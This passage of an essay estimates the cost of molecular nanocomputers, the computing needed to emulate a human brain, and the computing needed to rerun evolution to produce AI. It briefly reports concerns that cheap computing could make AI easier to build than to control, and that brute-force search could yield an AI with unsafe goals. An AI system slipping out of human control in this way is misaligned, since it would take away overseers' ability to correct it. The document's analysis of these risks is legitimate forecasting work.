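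It also assumes that energy and labour are cheap. Published estimates differ on whether the factory would need any energy. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* estimates that making a kilogram of product would take about as much energy as burning a kilogram of wood or coal releases, or about a dollar's worth of electricity. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas calculates that turning the feedstock into diamond-like material would release 12 megajoules per kilogram more than the machinery used, although joining small blocks into larger structures would use some of that energy. If an inefficient factory lost as much energy as the bonds it made contain, the loss would be about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, based on Freitas and Merkle's figure of 1.1 × 10^-18 joules per carbon atom. That would cost $1.50 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Freitas and Merkle describe one early assembler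 design as very inefficient, so its products would have cost more than that.

There is little evidence on labour needs. *The Spiral of Capability* predicts that a working plant would need very few people, because people can't handle molecules by hand and machines would have to do it. Its example is an imaginary company with a staff of two.

Rejected parts could affect the cost more than either. A failure rate of one in 2,000 placements would spoil about half of all rod-logic interlocks, roughly doubling their cost. At one in 200, only about one interlock in 1,100 would be built correctly. Unless the factory could recycle the rejects, a cost of $1 per kilogram would become $1,100. Rintamaki is sympathetic to the project but says that, despite Drexler's calculations, he will remain quite sceptical about the step to large products until he sees it happen.

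Computers could absorb such an increase better than almost any other product. A solid diamond the size of a sugar cube weighs 3.5 grams. Freitas and Merkle put the eventual manufacturing cost of a molecular memory at $1 to $1,000 per kilogram, and at those prices the cube would cost between a third of a cent and $3.50. The sugar-cube computer uses 100 kilowatts, or about $10 of electricity an hour. After 21 minutes the electricity would cost more than even a $3.50 cube, and over a year it would cost about $88,000. The pumps, refrigeration and power supply outside the cube would also cost far more than the cube, unless nanofactories made those too.

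### The price of a training run

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is on the scale of those for recent frontier AI models. If each operation took one instruction, rod logic, at 10^16 instructions per joule, would use 5 × 10^10 joules for the run. That is about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1,400 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A single sugar-cube computer would finish the run in just under six days.

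At the 10^21 operations per joule claimed for the reversible design of links and joints, the run would use 0.14 kilowatt-hours, which costs about a cent. A program that discards its intermediate results would need more energy than that. Erasing one 32-bit number per operation, at the Landauer limit, would take 13 kilowatt-hours, nearly a hundred times as much. That would still cost only $1.30, so the run would be very cheap even if the reversible figure is wrong by a large factor.

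The rod-logic figure has a smaller margin for error, and the $1,400 covers only the processors. The table shows how the electricity bill changes under less favourable assumptions. The allowances for cooling and waiting are illustrative round numbers.

| Assumption | Electricity for the run |
|---|---|
| Rod logic as claimed | $1,400 |
| Cooling takes as much power as computing | $2,800 |
| Processors spend 90% of the time waiting for data, with their clocks running | $14,000 |
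| Friction is 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure | $20,000 to $170,000 |
| Each floating-point operation takes 50 instructions | $70,000 |
| All of these together, with the highest friction | $170 million |

Together the assumptions make the run expensive, though no single one does. The last row is too pessimistic as a forecast, because designers could avoid much of the extra cost. A floating-point multiplier needs only a few thousand of the processor's million gates, so designers could include one instead of using 50 instructions for each multiplication. They could also stop the clock while a processor waits.

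Cheap hardware helps most with friction, because slower parts lose less energy to it. If friction were a thousand times Drexler's figure, using a thousand times as many processors, each at a thousandth of the speed, would offset the increase. The processors would fill about 110 cubic centimetres and weigh at most 380 grams, so they would cost at most 38 cents at $1 per kilogram, or $380 at $1,000 per kilogram. But the program would have to keep more than a quadrillion processors busy.

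The most serious omission from both efficiency figures is therefore the energy used to move data. Training a model means constantly passing numbers between processors and memory, and splitting the work among more processors generally means moving more data.

Electricity might also get cheaper. Drexler predicted in *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy* that stick-on solar film would cost less than 10 cents per square metre. If the film were 20 per cent efficient and received an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, 40 square metres would supply the training run's 14,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. That much film would cost less than $4, and most of the expense would be land, wiring and batteries. Unlike the computer, the film would be worthwhile only if manufacturing costs were very low. At $1,000 per kilogram, a silicon solar cell 0.4 millimetres thick would cost about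 $900 per square metre, which is too expensive to save money on electricity.

### Factories that make most of themselves

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that self-copying comes in degrees, whereas in the potato argument a machine either can or can't copy itself. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or even 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside.

This would have little effect on the price of each product. Suppose Freitas's household machine could make all but 100 grams of itself, and the missing part cost a million dollars. Spread over 44,000 kilograms of goods, that cost would add $23 per kilogram, or 8 cents for a sugar-cube computer.

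Relying on an outside supplier for even one part could greatly slow the growth in the number of factories, or stop it if the supplier refused to sell. Open Philanthropy reproduces a list of capabilities from *Nanosystems* that includes production systems able to double the capital stock in under 10^4 seconds, or just under three hours. At that rate, one factory could become a million in 20 doublings, which takes a little over two days. But if every factory needed a part from a supplier who makes 10,000 a year, a million factories would take a century, however fast the rest of each factory could copy itself.

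The missing part is more likely to be something made of a material the factory can't work with than a computer chip, since the argument is about factories that make computers. The four tools in *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* can build only with carbon and hydrogen, so a factory limited to those tools would have to buy anything that contained metal. Yudkowsky did not predict how nanotechnology would arrive, but he was willing to believe that factories might become cheaper and more self-sufficient in steps, with several countries at similar stages. In that case the price of computing would also fall in steps, rather than dropping a millionfold overnight.

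### Faults that nobody notices

Yudkowsky's other objection is about debugging. As far as he could see, Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were properly conservative except for one, that a failed component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects.

Engineers call a machine "fail-stop" if it halts when something goes wrong instead of producing bad output. Fail-stop machines make a huge factory much easier to run, because spare units can take over from the ones that have stopped. If a machine isn't fail-stop, a worn tool might occasionally leave a hydrogen atom off a part that still looks sound. The part could then go into a new factory, which would make bad parts of its own. A broken tool might also shed a reactive fragment that sticks to a neighboring machine.

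A finished computer can handle random faults fairly cheaply by running each calculation on three processors and taking a majority vote. This triples the energy and hardware, which on the claimed figures would raise the cost of the training run from $1,400 to $4,200. Voting doesn't help against a mistake in the design, because all three processors would make the same error.

Design mistakes are the stronger part of the objection. Yudkowsky compared hardware to software. Programmers control every bit in a computer, and copying a program costs almost nothing, yet it still takes millions of programmers to get programs to do what people want. If manufacturing became as easy as copying a file, hardware would have the same problem. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* also says design may be the largest part of a product's cost.

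A nanofactory would speed up some of this work, because engineers could build and test new prototypes on site. A computer also repeats the same parts many times. Drexler's processor has about as many interlocks as a microprocessor of around 1990 had transistors, and the sugar-cube-sized computer contains 1.7 trillion copies of it. But engineers would still have to design the memory, the links between processors and the cooling, and write software that could use all the processors at once.

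Suppose all that cost $10 billion. This would add $10,000 to the cost of each sugar-cube computer if a million were made. That is thousands of times the cost of making one, but only about the cost of running it on electricity for six weeks. If the developers sold only a hundred, each would have to bring in $100 million to recover the $10 billion. The debugging objection therefore applies mainly to the time and cost of building the first useful machine, and much less to the price of the millionth.

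*From Feynman to Nanofactories* expresses the hope that AI systems will take over engineering design and work thousands of times faster than human teams, with help from the cheap computers that nanofactories make. That could well speed up design once it was under way, but it can't explain how the first nanofactory and the first molecular computer would become cheap to design, because the cheap computers would not exist yet.

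### What customers would pay

A low production cost doesn't guarantee a low price. Freitas suggests that a household nanofactory might cost $10 to make and sell for $4,400. He expects manufacturers to stop owners from using it to make more nanofactories, since no company would want to fund a product that destroyed its own market. The purchase price would add 10 cents to the cost of each kilogram of goods, and he allows at least another 20 cents for taxes, licences, inspections, insurance and similar charges. Goods would therefore cost at least 30 cents per kilogram even if materials and energy were free.

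That is still very cheap by weight, but buyers care about how much computing they get for their money. A company with the only nanofactories could charge slightly less than the same amount of computing costs on ordinary chips. Freitas also mentions a business model in which the machine is free and the owner pays for each design. The price of computing would then depend on the licence fee.

*Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), an essay on how a company might profit from molecular manufacturing, goes further and recommends keeping computing expensive. It suggests that a company could first hide its nanofactories and sell computers only modestly better than its competitors', then share the technology with a few trusted partners, who would compete just enough not to look like a monopoly. Its main reason for limiting computing power is safety. It warns that abundant computing would make AI easier to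 build than to control, so it advises selling enough computing per dollar to dominate the market but far less than the technology allows.

Such a policy might not last. *Corporate Cornucopia* itself assumes that competitors would catch up within a few years and expects other countries and criminal organisations to ignore any patents on nanofactories. A single supplier willing to sell near cost would be enough to bring the price down. Governments might keep the price high for longer by taxing or rationing the machines.

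According to an essay from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit group concerned with threats to human survival, equipment that can copy itself should become inexpensive, "at least for those who already have some". Someone with a nanofactory, a working computer design and the right to use both would pay for little besides electricity, while everyone else would pay whatever the owners charged. On the rod-logic figures, an owner would get 10^19 instructions per second from a kilowatt of power, for 10 cents an hour.

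The first people with cheap computing would therefore probably be the developers' staff. *Corporate Cornucopia* considers them the largest risk, because some of a company's thousands of researchers might try to evolve an AI on its internal computers. The paper suggests giving them only low-power machines, or machines built for specific jobs such as simulating molecules, but calls this a stopgap.

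## Would it be enough to run a human brain in software?

Whether the 10^19 instructions per second from a kilowatt of rod logic could run a mind depends on how much computing a mind takes, and the obvious example to measure is the human brain. Published estimates run from 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Most of this spread comes from people asking different questions. Some ask how much computing would match what a brain can do, by any method. Others ask how much it would take to copy the workings of one particular brain, which depends on how small a part the copy has to include.

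### Scaling up from the retina

In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do. He estimated that it makes a million detections ten times per second. A robot's program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

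Scaling up by size assumes the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Bostrom thought the rest might well do less, because the retina's edge detection is a low-level task that evolution and learning have presumably optimised. But the estimate would be too low if the retina also does things the robot programs leave out.

A more important limitation is that the robot's program exists only because somebody worked out what the retina does and found a way to do it with less computation. Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows only 1,000 for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Bostrom pointed out that to get down to that, programmers would have to replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something much simpler, and nobody knew enough about the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to do so. He added that unless they could develop these replacements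 without first building a whole brain, the reduction in computation would come only after human-level AI existed. So 10^14 is an estimate for a mind whose builders understand it well, and a copy made without that understanding would probably need more.

### Counting the signals

Bostrom calculated his own upper estimate by multiplying 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded down to 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be noticed above the noise. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, added that more reliable processors would need less duplication.

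The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists more than a dozen estimates, including one that Freitas made in 1996 by the same method. Freitas assumed a tenth as many neurons as Bostrom, a fifth as many synapses on each, a tenth of the firing rate and a single bit per signal, and got 10^14. Each of these differences is tenfold or less, but together they amount to a factor of 2,500. Bostrom's number of neurons was closer to the modern count of about 86 billion.

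Merkle got his middle estimate of 2 × 10^15 by dividing the brain's power by the energy a nerve impulse uses to travel between two gaps in the fibre's insulation. Treating smaller parts of the brain as its computing elements gives much higher figures. Sandberg and Bostrom list one estimate of 10^23, based on individual protein molecules, and one of 10^28, based on the building blocks of the cell's internal scaffolding switching every nanosecond.

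In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain at its tasks. The methods based on the brain's mechanisms gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. He assumed the right software, so his figures, like Moravec's, are not estimates for copying a brain neuron by neuron.

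### How much detail does a copy need?

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brain emulation is infeasible unless the brain has "scale separation", meaning there is a level below which the details don't matter. You can copy a computer by reproducing its bits and ignoring its electric currents, because small variations in the currents don't affect its logic. Turbulent air has no such level, because its small eddies affect the large ones.

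Their roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, estimates the computing needed at each possible level. The table adds the power that molecular computers would use, counting each floating-point operation as one instruction.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Rod logic | Links and rotary joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 0.1 W | 1 µW |
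| Firing of individual neurons | 10^18 (corrected: 10^19) | 1 kW | 10 mW |
| Voltages and currents along each neuron | 10^22 | 1 MW | 10 W |
| Small molecules in each part of a neuron | 10^25 | 1 GW | 10 kW |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 | 10 GW | 100 kW |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 100 GW | 1 MW |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^14 W | 1 GW |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 10^27 W | 10^22 W |

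Each figure should be the number of things tracked, times the operations needed to update one of them, times the updates per second. For firing neurons, the roadmap gives 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second. The product is 10^19 operations per second, ten times the printed value, and the power figures in the table use the corrected number.

The row for voltages and currents is ambiguous. It divides the neurons into 10^15 short compartments and allows 1,000 operations "per ms per compartment". Taken literally, that is 10^21 operations per second, but the table gives 10^22. The printed figure is right if the 1,000 operations cover one time step, a tenth of a millisecond. If each of the ten quantities in a compartment needs its own 1,000 operations per time step, the total is 10^23. An appendix gives only 1.2 × 10^18 for a similar model, apparently because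 it uses 1,200 operations per second where the table uses 1,000 per millisecond. The arithmetic in the other rows is correct.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between firing neurons and small molecules. The computing needed at those two levels differs by a factor of about one million to ten million. Rod logic could run a person at the lower end on the power of an electric heater. Running one person at the upper end would take the output of a large power station, unless the reversible design works as claimed. The Blue Brain figure of 4.2 × 10^23, which Stiefel and Coggan used for their energy objection, falls within this range. Two participants thought the first emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes. Tracking every molecule with rod logic would use more power than the Sun gives off.

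In the most thorough recent review, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating a simplified mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations per second. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations per second. But the summary on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives about 10^19 for a human brain, which agrees with the corrected roadmap. Human neurons may need more computing than mouse neurons, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

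Better programming could lower the roadmap's figure. That figure is for a computer that updates every connection every millisecond, but a neuron that fires ten times per second sends nothing in 99 per cent of those milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend "event-driven" software, which works mainly when a signal arrives.

A simulated brain also needs a body, or at least something that sends it signals and responds to its commands. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a complete body would take about 10^14 operations per second, and convincing surroundings several times that. This is negligible if the brain itself takes 10^19, but if Moravec's estimate for the brain is right, the body and surroundings would take more computing than the brain.

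### All of humanity on a desktop

Merkle claimed that one desktop computer could equal a billion or more people. Yudkowsky (2008) later wrote that molecular nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than the brains of everyone alive combined. The calculation below applies this claim to today's population of eight billion.

| Operations per second for one brain | For eight billion brains | Rod logic | Links and rotary joints |
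|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 8 × 10^23 | 80 MW | 800 W |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 80 GW | 800 kW |
| 10^19 | 8 × 10^28 | 8 TW | 80 MW |

Of these figures, only 800 watts is a plausible load for a desktop computer. The claim therefore holds only if the low estimate for the brain is right and the reversible design is as efficient as claimed. If the clock loses as much energy as the microscope measurements suggest, the 800 watts becomes a few hundred kilowatts, and the claim fails even on Moravec's figure. With rod logic, the processors would fill 800 of the sugar cubes and fit under a desk, but they would need a power station. Yudkowsky does cite Merkle and Drexler's paper on helical logic, which is also a reversible design.

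Yudkowsky was talking about processing power, but running eight billion people would also take memory, which is a harder problem. Moravec allowed 8 × 10^14 bits for one brain. At the density Freitas gives for register memory, 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre, eight billion brains would fill 640 litres, or about two refrigerators. The Zanichelli group's estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes per brain raises this to 6 to 19 cubic metres. Freitas's denser molecular tape would be a poor substitute, because an emulation has to update most of its data at every time step.

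The wider argument doesn't require running eight billion minds at first. A kilowatt of rod logic would run 100,000 minds on Moravec's estimate, 100 on Bostrom's and one on the corrected figure for firing neurons. So even if the desktop claim is wrong by a factor of a billion, molecular computers would supply enough computing for at least one mind on most of these estimates.

### Scanning with molecular machines

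Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation requires three things: computing, a scan of the brain, and a way to turn the scan into a working model. Recordings of a person's life are no substitute for a scan. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience would come to less than 2 × 10^14 bits, while a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, each with its own strength and its own pair of neurons to connect. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up.

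Writers on nanotechnology have proposed two ways to scan a brain with it. In the first, which destroys the brain, Merkle (1994) described dividing it into 3.2 × 10^15 blocks. Over three years, a molecular machine would take each block apart and record the type and position of every atom. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the blocks as cubes 0.4 micrometres wide, but those would add up to only about 200 cubic centimetres. Blocks of 0.4 *cubic* micrometres would make a whole brain. Each would contain about 4 × 10^10 atoms, so a machine would have to remove some 400 atoms per second, which is slow compared with the million operations per second in *Nanosystems*.

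Removing atoms from a brain is much harder than placing them in a product, because a disassembler has to identify whatever it finds, whereas a factory's inputs are known in advance. Large molecules probably won't come out in one piece, and breaking them up leaves reactive fragments that may rearrange before the machine can record them. Sandberg and Bostrom expect disassembly to need significantly more complex technology than assembly, and probably mature nanofactories to build the machines. This route would therefore come after cheap molecular computing, possibly long after.

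The second proposal leaves the patient alive. About 10^12 tiny machines would settle in or on the neurons and record their activity, and a network of fibres would carry the data out. In Freitas's design, the fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the volume of blood in the brain, so they might obstruct blood flow if they ran inside the vessels. It is also unclear whether activity alone would reveal the brain's wiring and memories, though the machines might be able to probe the cells directly. Sandberg and Bostrom did not think the prospects for scanning without destroying the brain were good.

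The scan may not need nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the most probable way to get one, but he acknowledged in a footnote Merkle's 1989 suggestion that ordinary improvements in microscopy might be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what such a scan would require. An electron microscope can already resolve the thinnest nerve fibres if the brain is cut into slices 50 nanometres thick and each pixel covers 5 by 5 nanometres. A whole human brain at that resolution has 1.1 × 10^21 pixels. If only a tenth of them needed full resolution, a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each, every beam reading a million pixels per second, would finish in less than four years. A single-beam microscope of 2008 would have needed about 200 years to scan 10 cubic millimetres.

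### What scans and models have achieved

Progress since then has come through microscopes and software, as Merkle suggested it might. A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system. The table draws on both versions of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain or nervous system volume | Connections mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
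| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 mm³ | All, in about ten datasets | Some basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | All, in a female brain and a male central nervous system | Responses of neurons and circuits involved in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Control of eye position, and turning to follow a moving scene |
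| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, mostly not proofread | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred connections |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | About 1 mm³, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to map ten times that volume, which is still only 2 or 3 per cent of the mouse's brain. Some simulations on large clusters of graphics chips approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons, and nobody has a human connectome to put into them. These simulations test the computers and provide almost no evidence about whether a copied brain would work.

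The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish maps, but at $100 per neuron a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the expense is in checking the computer's tracing of each nerve fibre. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated the cost for a whole mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years.

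A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume, so the same job would take 60,000 microscopes and $600 billion to $900 billion for the images alone. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI tracing methods make so many fewer errors that proofreading costs about as much as imaging. If that held for a whole human brain, the total would be $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Nanofactories could help by making microscopes cheap, without having to take any brains apart.

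Another method, expansion microscopy, uses ordinary light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Researchers swell the tissue until the synapses are visible. They can also label particular proteins and mark each neuron with its own molecular barcode, so that software can match up broken pieces of the same cell.

The labels matter because electron microscope images show which neurons connect, but very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly and how fast a neuron responds. Researchers therefore also want recordings from the living animal, ideally the same one they later scan. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons, generally at rates too slow to detect single impulses. Zanichelli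 and colleagues expect such recordings of a whole mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

The roadmap proposed avoiding this problem by working out what each neuron does from its scan. It listed whether this could be done as one of the main uncertainties, and the problem remains unsolved. Molecular disassembly may have its clearest advantage over a microscope here, since a record of every molecule would include every receptor and ion channel. Scientists would still have to know what those molecules do together. In 2008 they knew of more than 200 substances that adjust how neurons behave, and current models still mostly omit them.

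The summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the bottleneck in brain emulation. It says faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could become possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that simulating a human brain is a few decades away. Because computing isn't the bottleneck, cheap molecular computers would do little directly to shorten that wait.

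Molecular computers could make the arrival of human brain emulation more abrupt. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if computing power were the last requirement to be met, people would see emulations of mice and then of larger animals before any human one, as computers gradually improved. But if the last obstacle were image interpretation or the modelling of neurons, powerful enough computers would already exist, and a small project could go quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans. Molecular computers would make the second case more likely.

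### Would AI come first anyway?

Yudkowsky doubted that emulation would be the first route to superintelligence. His argument starts from what anyone would need in order to scan a person into a computer and then make the copy smarter:

- The computer must be considerably more powerful than the brain, because it has to simulate all the biological machinery that affects the result.
- The scanner must be so good that, for years beforehand, researchers would have had extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits and would have been trying to understand them.
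- Improving the copy means altering a brain that evolution did not design for alteration. That requires knowing how its high-level functions work, since even a change in the balance of brain chemicals can cause mental illness.

He concluded that anyone with all this would have vastly more computing than AI requires, and probably far better cognitive science too. He compared the project to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be even harder than building the aeroplane.

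Sandberg and Bostrom's account of emulation suggests that to copy a brain, you need to know how its parts behave and how they connect, but not why the arrangement is intelligent. If intelligence is very hard to understand, AI researchers might not know what to program, however much computing they had, but people copying brains wouldn't need to know. Detailed pictures of a brain don't guarantee understanding, though. Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and nearly forty years later the models based on it reproduced only some of what the worm does.

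The worm is an awkward example for both sides, though, because it shows that a wiring diagram doesn't quickly lead to either a theory of intelligence or a faithful copy. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation can't succeed without some understanding of function, because researchers have to know which details to record and how to test the result. They also say that partial success could help AI, for example if the learning rules of the cortex turned out to be efficient to simulate. Yudkowsky's argument gets stronger the more understanding emulation needs.

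His third point is easier to get around. A copy doesn't have to be smarter to be useful, because its owners could run it faster or make more copies without altering the mind. If each brain needs 10^19 operations per second, a rod-logic computer the size of a sugar cube could run a hundred copies of a good engineer, or perhaps one copy at a hundred times normal speed. Emulation could therefore matter before anybody knew how to improve a mind, but that doesn't make it any more likely to arrive before AI.

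So far, events have fit Yudkowsky's ordering, though not quite for his reasons. AI has advanced far without molecular computers or a scan of any human brain, while the best emulation work is still on flies and worms. Researchers who map brains now use some of that AI to trace neurons.

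## Could enough computing replace an understanding of intelligence?

Brain emulation would reproduce intelligence without explaining it, but it would first require a brain scan. Brute-force AI needs neither a scan nor a theory of intelligence. A programmer writes a procedure that generates candidate programs, tests them on a set of tasks, and keeps and varies the ones that do best. The argument is that, with enough computing, this will eventually produce a mind that nobody knew how to design. Evolution is the precedent, since human brains evolved without anyone understanding intelligence.

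Yudkowsky expected someone to do this with nanocomputers and "brute-force an unFriendly AI", meaning one whose goals nobody had made safe. A commenter doubted that "any realistic amount of computing power" would be enough and asked for an argument that it was plausible.

If brute force means trying every possible program, the commenter is right. There are 2^n programs of n bits, so a computer that performed 10^41 operations could run only one operation for each 136-bit program, and 136 bits is just 17 characters of text. The search therefore has to be guided, with small improvements leading to larger ones, as in evolution.

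### The price of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it in their own way. The second, the brute-force argument, is that engineers will have computers fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution. Only the second yields an estimate of how much computing would be needed.

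Shulman and Bostrom's estimate leaves out evolution before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10^24 neurons in total, and Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10^10 operations per second, depending on the detail. Simulating a billion years in one year multiplies this by 10^9, so the computer must perform between 10^34 and 10^44 operations per second. The paper prints 10^31 for the lower figure, a thousand times less than its inputs imply.

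Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which forecast AI from several "biological anchors", counted total operations instead of a rate. She assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, with 10^21 of them alive at once, each performing 10^4 operations per second for 10^16 seconds. These figures multiply to 10^41 operations, though the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10^45 for the same anchor. Shulman and Bostrom's corrected lower figure is close to her product, at 3 × 10^41 operations over a year.

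If each operation counts as one instruction, rod logic would need 10^25 joules for 10^41 operations. To finish in a year, it would draw 3 × 10^17 watts, nearly twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The reversible design of links and joints, at its claimed 10^21 operations per joule, would draw 3 × 10^12 watts over the same year. This is close to the world's average electricity use, and the year's electricity would cost about $2.8 trillion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

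The table shows the power needed to finish in one year. The middle column reduces the reversible design's efficiency by a factor of 300, roughly the loss that the microscope measurements suggest for its clock.

| Estimate | Rod logic | Links and joints, with clock losses | Links and joints, as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3 × 10^17 W | 10^15 W | 3 × 10^12 W |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low (corrected) | 10^18 W | 3 × 10^15 W | 10^13 W |
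| Shulman and Bostrom, high | 10^28 W | 3 × 10^25 W | 10^23 W |

So unless engineers can improve on evolution, molecular computers could rerun it only if reversible computing works almost exactly as claimed. Rod logic would still need about 900 times the world's electricity even if the run took a century. Evolutionary search also suits a reversible machine poorly, because it discards nearly every candidate it tries. Undoing each failed trial by Bennett's method would at least double the work. If the machine erased just one 32-bit number per operation, the Landauer limit alone would bring the power to 3 × 10^14 watts, about 85 times the world's electricity use.

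### Improving on evolution

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution was inefficient at producing intelligence. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Much of selection was driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so even a useful gain in intelligence could be selected against. An engineer could reward intelligence directly and set tests that get gradually harder.

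Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would cut the power needed for the rod-logic run to 3 × 10^12 watts, the same as the reversible design would need without any saving. With 10, rod logic would need 30 megawatts. With 25, the whole search would take 10^16 operations, which a laptop could perform in a day.

The efficiency of the search therefore matters far more than the efficiency of the hardware. Rod logic makes the difference only if a more efficient search reduces the computing needed enough to bring it within rod logic's reach, but not so much that conventional hardware would do. Making the search more efficient, however, takes some understanding of intelligence. To reward intelligence directly, for example, an engineer needs a test of intelligence that a program can't pass with a trick. Computing can substitute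 for understanding, and the practical question is how much computing it takes to make up for a given lack of understanding.

Cotra's lowest anchor is the "lifetime anchor," which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains as the computing that a human brain performs while it matures. At 10^15 operations per second, that is about 10^24 operations in thirty years, which would cost less than $3 in electricity on rod logic. Rerunning evolution would take 10^17 times as much computing. A child can learn with so little because evolution has already shaped the child's brain, so the lifetime anchor assumes that somebody has found an equally good starting design.

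### A world to evolve in

Both evolution estimates count only the computation done by neurons. A critic of Cotra's report objected that neurons need something to respond to, so the computer would also have to simulate their environment.

One reply was that simulating the animals' environment might take fairly little computing. If it got 4 × 10^24 operations per second, less than half of what Cotra allowed for the animals, each patch of the Earth's surface ten metres square would have about 10^12 operations per second. That is roughly what a good graphics card provides, and enough for a detailed game world. But 10^21 worms would have to share the total, leaving each with only a few thousand operations per second for everything it touches. If every worm needed a modest graphics card of its own, the total would rise by a factor of about ten million, and even the reversible design would need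 nearly 200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the search needs anything like this. They think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Games provide some support for this view. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Simulating the rules of Go takes almost no computing. But Go has an exact definition of winning, and nobody has written down a small set of rules for a game that only a generally intelligent player could win.

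Sending the candidates into the real world in robot bodies would avoid the computing needed for simulation, but they would then have to live in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important evolutionary steps this way might take millions of years.

### Was evolution lucky?

The estimates also depend on one run being enough. If human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the people on that planet would find that evolution had produced their ancestors, just as they would if intelligence arose almost everywhere. They can't infer from their own existence whether intelligence is rare or common. This observation selection effect weakens the argument that because evolution produced intelligence, a similar search would too. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, an engineer should expect to need about a million runs, at 10^41 operations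 each.

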